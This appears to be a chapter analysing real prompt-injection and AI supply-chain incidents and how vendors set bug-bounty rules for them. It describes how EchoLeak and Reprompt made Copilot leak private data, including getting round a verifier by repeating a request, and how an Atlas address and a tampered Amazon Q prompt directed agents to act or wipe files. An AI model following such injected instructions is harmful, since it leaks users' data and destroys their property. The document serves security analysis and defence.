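In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the target and decided what the attacker could do. Reports about real products are messier evidence. The person who reports a flaw often sells protection against it, the company responsible may write the only official account, and the reports leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Case reports therefore can't show how often an assumption fails, but one well-documented case can show that it failed in a product people use. Many cases are demonstrations by researchers, which show that an attack was possible but not that it harmed anyone.

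### EchoLeak, an ordinary indirect injection

In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions to someone whose company used Copilot. When that person later asked Copilot about their work, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak private data. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

Most published defences address this situation. The user's question was genuine, nobody had altered Microsoft's instructions, and no adversary ran any of the tools. Only the email was hostile, and it came through a channel the designers already had reason to distrust. In the cases below, at least one of the other components failed.

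### Links that write the user's message

Many assistants accept a question as part of a web link. When somebody opens the link, the assistant runs the question as if the user had typed it. In *Reprompt*, researchers at Varonis, a data security company, used this feature to attack Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. The victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's own website. The attacker's text then arrived in the user's turn, in a session where the victim was already signed in.

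Copilot also had a verifier, which failed for a separate reason. The verifier could remove private data from a web address before Copilot fetched it, but Varonis found that it checked only the first request, so an attacker could get around it by making Copilot repeat the request. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but sent it in the second.

The attacker's server could then answer each request with a further instruction. In the sequence Varonis describes, the attacker used these instructions to ask for the user's location, whatever information Copilot had about the user, and a summary of their last conversation. The replies were ordinary web content, which Copilot should have treated as untrusted, but the message in the link included an instruction to follow them. Penman's successful attacks also relied on permission to follow a passage,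 but here the attacker gave that permission in the user's name.

Varonis reports no victims. Microsoft patched the flaw, which did not affect the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June 2026, Varonis announced SearchLeak, a similar attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search that also uses a link to fill in the prompt. SearchLeak is more dangerous because an assistant inside a company can read whatever its user can read. The second attack also suggests that the first patch fixed one product without removing the assumption that text in the user's turn comes from the user.

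Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that companies used "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites to open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it. If the assistant stored that instruction, it could bias the advice the user received long afterwards. The report does not establish how many assistants stored one. Microsoft has added protections to Copilot and is still adding more.

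Someone who clicked one of these buttons wanted a summary, just as the employee who pasted in the "payment helper" wanted advice on invoices. But links are easier to deal with than pasted text, because the host can identify which text came from the link. Varonis recommends treating that text as untrusted for the whole conversation. A host could also show the text and wait for the user to press a key, but someone expecting a summary may not read a long prompt before agreeing to it.

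### A web address that becomes a command

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has one bar for both web addresses and requests to its agent. In *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*, Jordà (2025) showed that a malformed web address could contain instructions for the agent. Atlas could not open the address, so it treated the whole text as a request from the user. According to SC Media, browsers commonly run a web search on plain text, whereas Atlas passed it to ChatGPT by default.

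An attacker could put the false address behind a "Copy link" button and wait for someone to paste it. Jordà, who works for the security company NeuralTrust, demonstrated only that the agent would open NeuralTrust's website. He suggests that an attacker could also have the agent delete files from the user's Google Drive. The agent might ask for confirmation first, since OpenAI says it often designs agents to do so before consequential actions.

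NeuralTrust published the attack on the day it found it, 24 October 2025, so the post includes no reply or fix from OpenAI. Jordà recommends that the browser have users choose explicitly between opening an address and asking the agent, and never switch between them without permission. This would remove the ambiguity with little inconvenience to honest users.

OpenAI's two definitions of prompt injection treat this case differently. Its general explanation describes a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who gets instructions into the conversation. The false address fits that definition because a stranger wrote it. A later OpenAI article about Atlas describes the attack as malicious instructions in content that the agent processes. That fits a hostile web page better than text in the address bar, which reaches the agent as the user's own request.

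### Standing instructions that somebody changed

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives an example in which someone had asked for a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI also said that its review process for prompt changes had been bypassed.

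This was a real incident that reached the public, and it showed that unapproved changes can reach the system prompt. The explanation comes from xAI, which was responsible for the prompt, and outsiders cannot check who made the change or why. But it fits the symptoms, since a changed system prompt would affect many unrelated conversations at once.

The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. After the May incident, xAI promised further checks on employees, and it has published Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, but it helps only if xAI runs the text it publishes. It would also do little against a prompt like PARASITE's, which looks harmless, whereas the change to Grok was crude enough that users noticed it quickly.

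An outsider can sometimes reach the system prompt too. In February 2026, CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, pointed an AI agent at Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found a part of the system that required no login and was open to SQL injection. The agent gained read and write access to the database, which also held Lilli's system prompts. An attacker could therefore have used SQL injection, the attack prompt injection is named after, to change the instructions behind every answer without tricking a language model.

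CodeWall says its agent could have rewritten the prompts with one command, but does not claim that it did. CodeWall reported its findings to McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected parts of the system the next day. McKinsey says its own review found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party accessed client data. CodeWall says the database held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the case for separating prompts from other data depends only on the agent's write access.

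CodeWall also claims that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs. This is too strong, because a company can log changes to its database, although it has to set this up and check the logs. The fixes CodeWall lists closed the entry point and took a development system offline. They do not include storing the prompts separately or signing them, which would offer some protection if another intruder got into the database.

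### Tools and software that turned hostile

The postmark-mcp case is a real-world rug pull. Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. It says that somebody used its name to publish a package on npm, a public library of software, as a tool for sending email from AI agents. The publisher built trust over fifteen versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server.

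Koi, the security company that found the change, says the attacker had copied Postmark's genuine code and added a single line. Most defences against injection would have missed this, and so would a check on the request, because the tool added the extra recipient after the model's call. Pinning the earlier version would have prevented it. Requiring fresh approval for each update would also have worked if the reviewer had noticed the new line.

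Koi estimates that about 300 organisations used the package and that it copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi admits these are guesses, based on 1,500 weekly downloads and the assumptions that one in five was in active use and that each user accounted for 10 to 50 emails a day. One developer or automated system may download a package many times, so the number of organisations affected and the scale of the theft remain uncertain, although the theft itself is well established.

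After Koi contacted the developer, he removed the package from npm without explanation. This protected only new users, because copies people had already installed would continue to forward their email. Postmark told users to uninstall the package, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords they had sent by email.

Impersonation of this kind has continued. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an npm package posing as the official MCP server for the Postgres database. The package's code ran during installation and sent details of the computer to an outside server. A defence that monitors an agent's tool calls acts too late to prevent this harm, which occurs before the agent makes any calls.

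In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into the official Amazon Q extension, which adds a coding assistant to the editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to an access token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

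According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), malicious code added to the extension started Amazon's command-line assistant with a new prompt, which asked it to wipe the computer and delete the customer's cloud resources. The attacker had in effect forged a user's request rather than altered the system prompt. A defence that compared the assistant's actions with that request would have found that they matched.

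AWS says a syntax error stopped the attacker's code from running, so customers were not harmed. The company replaced the token, removed the code and released a clean version. A more limited token or a review before release would have addressed the cause. A better prompt-injection defence would have been the wrong remedy, because someone who can run code on a developer's computer can delete files without an assistant.

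### Defences that do not depend on who wrote the request

OpenAI and Microsoft accept that some injections will succeed. OpenAI divides an attack into a source, through which the attacker influences the agent, and a sink, an ability the attacker could use to cause harm. The source might be an email, and the sink a tool that opens web addresses. Safe Url guards one such sink by checking what ChatGPT sends to third parties.

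Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack. Its system prompts, spotlighting and detectors are probabilistic. One of its deterministic defences followed a report from Rehberger, the researcher who demonstrated SpAIware. An injection could make an assistant put an image in its reply, with private data in the image's web address. The user's browser would then send the data when it loaded the image. Microsoft blocked that route without having to recognise every injection that might use it.

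Controls at the sink can still work when assumptions about the user fail. Spotlighting does not help with a Reprompt link, because the link's text arrives as the user's own. But a rule against putting private data in web addresses applies no matter who wrote the request. Copilot had such a rule, and the attack succeeded because the rule did not cover every request. Covering every request is the condition called complete mediation in Dongol's proofs.

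Microsoft relies on the user's explicit consent where it cannot sufficiently detect or limit an attack by other means. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can write an email, but the user has to approve and send it. OpenAI also asks users to check confirmations carefully, give specific instructions and watch the agent on sensitive websites. It lets them run the Atlas agent while logged out of websites, which limits what an attacker can reach even if the user doesn't notice the attack.

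### Which reports earn a reward

Many developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The rules indicate which failures a developer accepts as its own, although it may also fix flaws that it does not pay for. The rules are harder to write for AI systems. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI flaws often involve probabilistic behaviour and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

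In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems that may not meet its definition of a security flaw. An injection counts if, at least half the time, an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Jailbreaks do not count, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds, such as those involving biological risks.

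The 2024 version of Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems ranks an injection by the harm it causes and how much the victim must do for it to work. An attack that steals another user's data is "critical" if it needs no action by that user, and "important" if it needs one or more clicks. An attack that only changes the model's output counts as a content issue, not a security flaw. Microsoft says its Copilot bounty typically pays nothing for injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker.

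Under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which it has since replaced, Google accepted reports of injections that victims could not see and that changed their accounts or property. It also accepted reports of injections into tools that made decisions directly affecting other people. The current programme began in October 2025, and SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's main products, and $15,000 for those that steal sensitive data.

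| Report | OpenAI, March 2026 | Microsoft | Google, older rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text makes a victim's agent cause harm | accepted if it works at least half the time | accepted if it affects security, with lower severity if the victim has to click | accepted if the victim cannot see it and it changes their account or property |
| A user extracts the system prompt | accepted if it exposes OpenAI's proprietary information | excluded in the 2024 classification | accepted only if the prompt contains sensitive information |
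| A user jailbreaks their own session | excluded from the public programme | typically unrewarded if only the attacker is affected | excluded |

OpenAI's threshold of one half is a sensible way to avoid reports that nobody can reproduce, but it doesn't measure safety. An attack that works on one agent in five would fall below the threshold, yet a criminal who sent it to 1,000 people whose agents read their email would hijack about 200 agents. OpenAI's example, the email about restructuring, would only just meet the threshold.

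None of these rules excludes a report just because the victim clicked something. Microsoft treats a click as a reason for lower severity, and OpenAI's wording covers a stranger's text without specifying how it reaches the agent. The number of clicks is only a rough guide to danger. The researchers who found EchoLeak described it as needing none, but Varonis points out that the victim had to enter a prompt. For someone who uses Copilot every day, that is no more careless than receiving an email. A Reprompt link needs one click and no prompt.

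### Victims who are not users

Excluding attacks on oneself is easy to justify when nobody else can be hurt. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that Google left out jailbreaks partly because they typically affect only the user's own session and their impact is hard to assess. Google also found it difficult to tell whether two jailbreaks were the same discovery, which matters when only the first person to report a flaw gets paid.

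But a user can attack their own session and hurt somebody else. If the dishonest clerk persuades the finance assistant to pay a friend, the company is the victim. OpenAI's bounty for hijacked agents covers injection by third parties, and the clerk is not a third party. Under Microsoft's Copilot rule, coverage would depend on whether the employer counts as a user.

There is a good argument for leaving this risk with the company, since the model's developer does not know which payments the clerk is allowed to make. But the arrangement fails if the company believes it bought protection from "prompt injection" and does not realise that it is responsible for the clerk.

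Responsibility can also be divided between suppliers. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, even though Microsoft's products use those models. This is reasonable for a weakness in the model itself, but a case like Reprompt depends on how the product fills in the prompt, what the model does with it and which requests the product checks. Customers see only the assistant, so they can't easily tell which company should fix a flaw.

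Developers can widen the boundary in ways that benefit customers. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft has extended its bounties to all its products and to some third-party code. OpenAI's safety bounty includes risks involving MCP, but researchers must follow the terms of any third party whose tools they test, and an impostor like the publisher of postmark-mcp is unlikely to permit testing.

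### Why reports are a poor count of attacks

These rules also affect which flaws become public. A researcher who hopes to be paid has little reason to report a system prompt leak to Microsoft, whatever the leak contains. Microsoft's Copilot bounty also typically pays nothing for patterns the company is already trying to address broadly, so a common, well-known weakness could produce few reports.

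Microsoft says indirect injection is one of the most widely used techniques in the AI flaws people report to it. These reports show what researchers find, and most researchers are looking for flaws rather than attacking customers. The technique could be much less common in real attacks, or more common in those that leave no obvious trace, such as when an email tool quietly adds a recipient.

OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers make significant use of prompt injection. A few months later, Microsoft described companies using links to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. The statements are compatible, since they concern different companies' products and the second concerns marketing more than theft. But each company can report only what it has detected, and neither statement gives a rate of attacks per user or per task, so a business cannot calculate its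 own chance of being attacked from either.

### Files that a user opened and tools that a user installed

Some disagreements are about how much a user has agreed to. In August 2025, Rehberger reported on his blog, Embrace The Red, that injections in files could affect Amazon Q Developer and Kiro, another coding tool from AWS. In one post, he claimed that an attacker could run code on the developer's computer. AWS responded in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that the attacks required an open chat session and "intentional access to a malicious file".

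AWS took the reports seriously, publishing a security bulletin that it marked as important. The conditions it described also matter, because an attack that needs a developer to have a conversation open and read a particular file is less dangerous than one that works on an idle computer. A developer who downloads a stranger's project also takes some risk by opening it, with or without an AI assistant.

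The word "intentional" is harder to defend, because it is fair to hold users responsible for a decision only if they know they are making it. Someone who asks an assistant to search a project intends it to read the files, not to follow instructions inside them. AWS acknowledges that commands used in the attack could run without a person's confirmation, and that invisible characters could sometimes obscure them. A developer in that position had no chance to refuse, and might have seen nothing wrong even after opening the file.

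The people who installed postmark-mcp chose to do so based on false information. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package and advises users to trust only what its official documentation lists. Following that advice would have protected them, and Postmark could not have prevented a stranger from copying its public code. But Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm, so a developer who searched there would have found the impostor but no genuine package. The impostor's code was also nearly identical to Postmark's, and for fifteen versions the tool did what developers had installed it to do.
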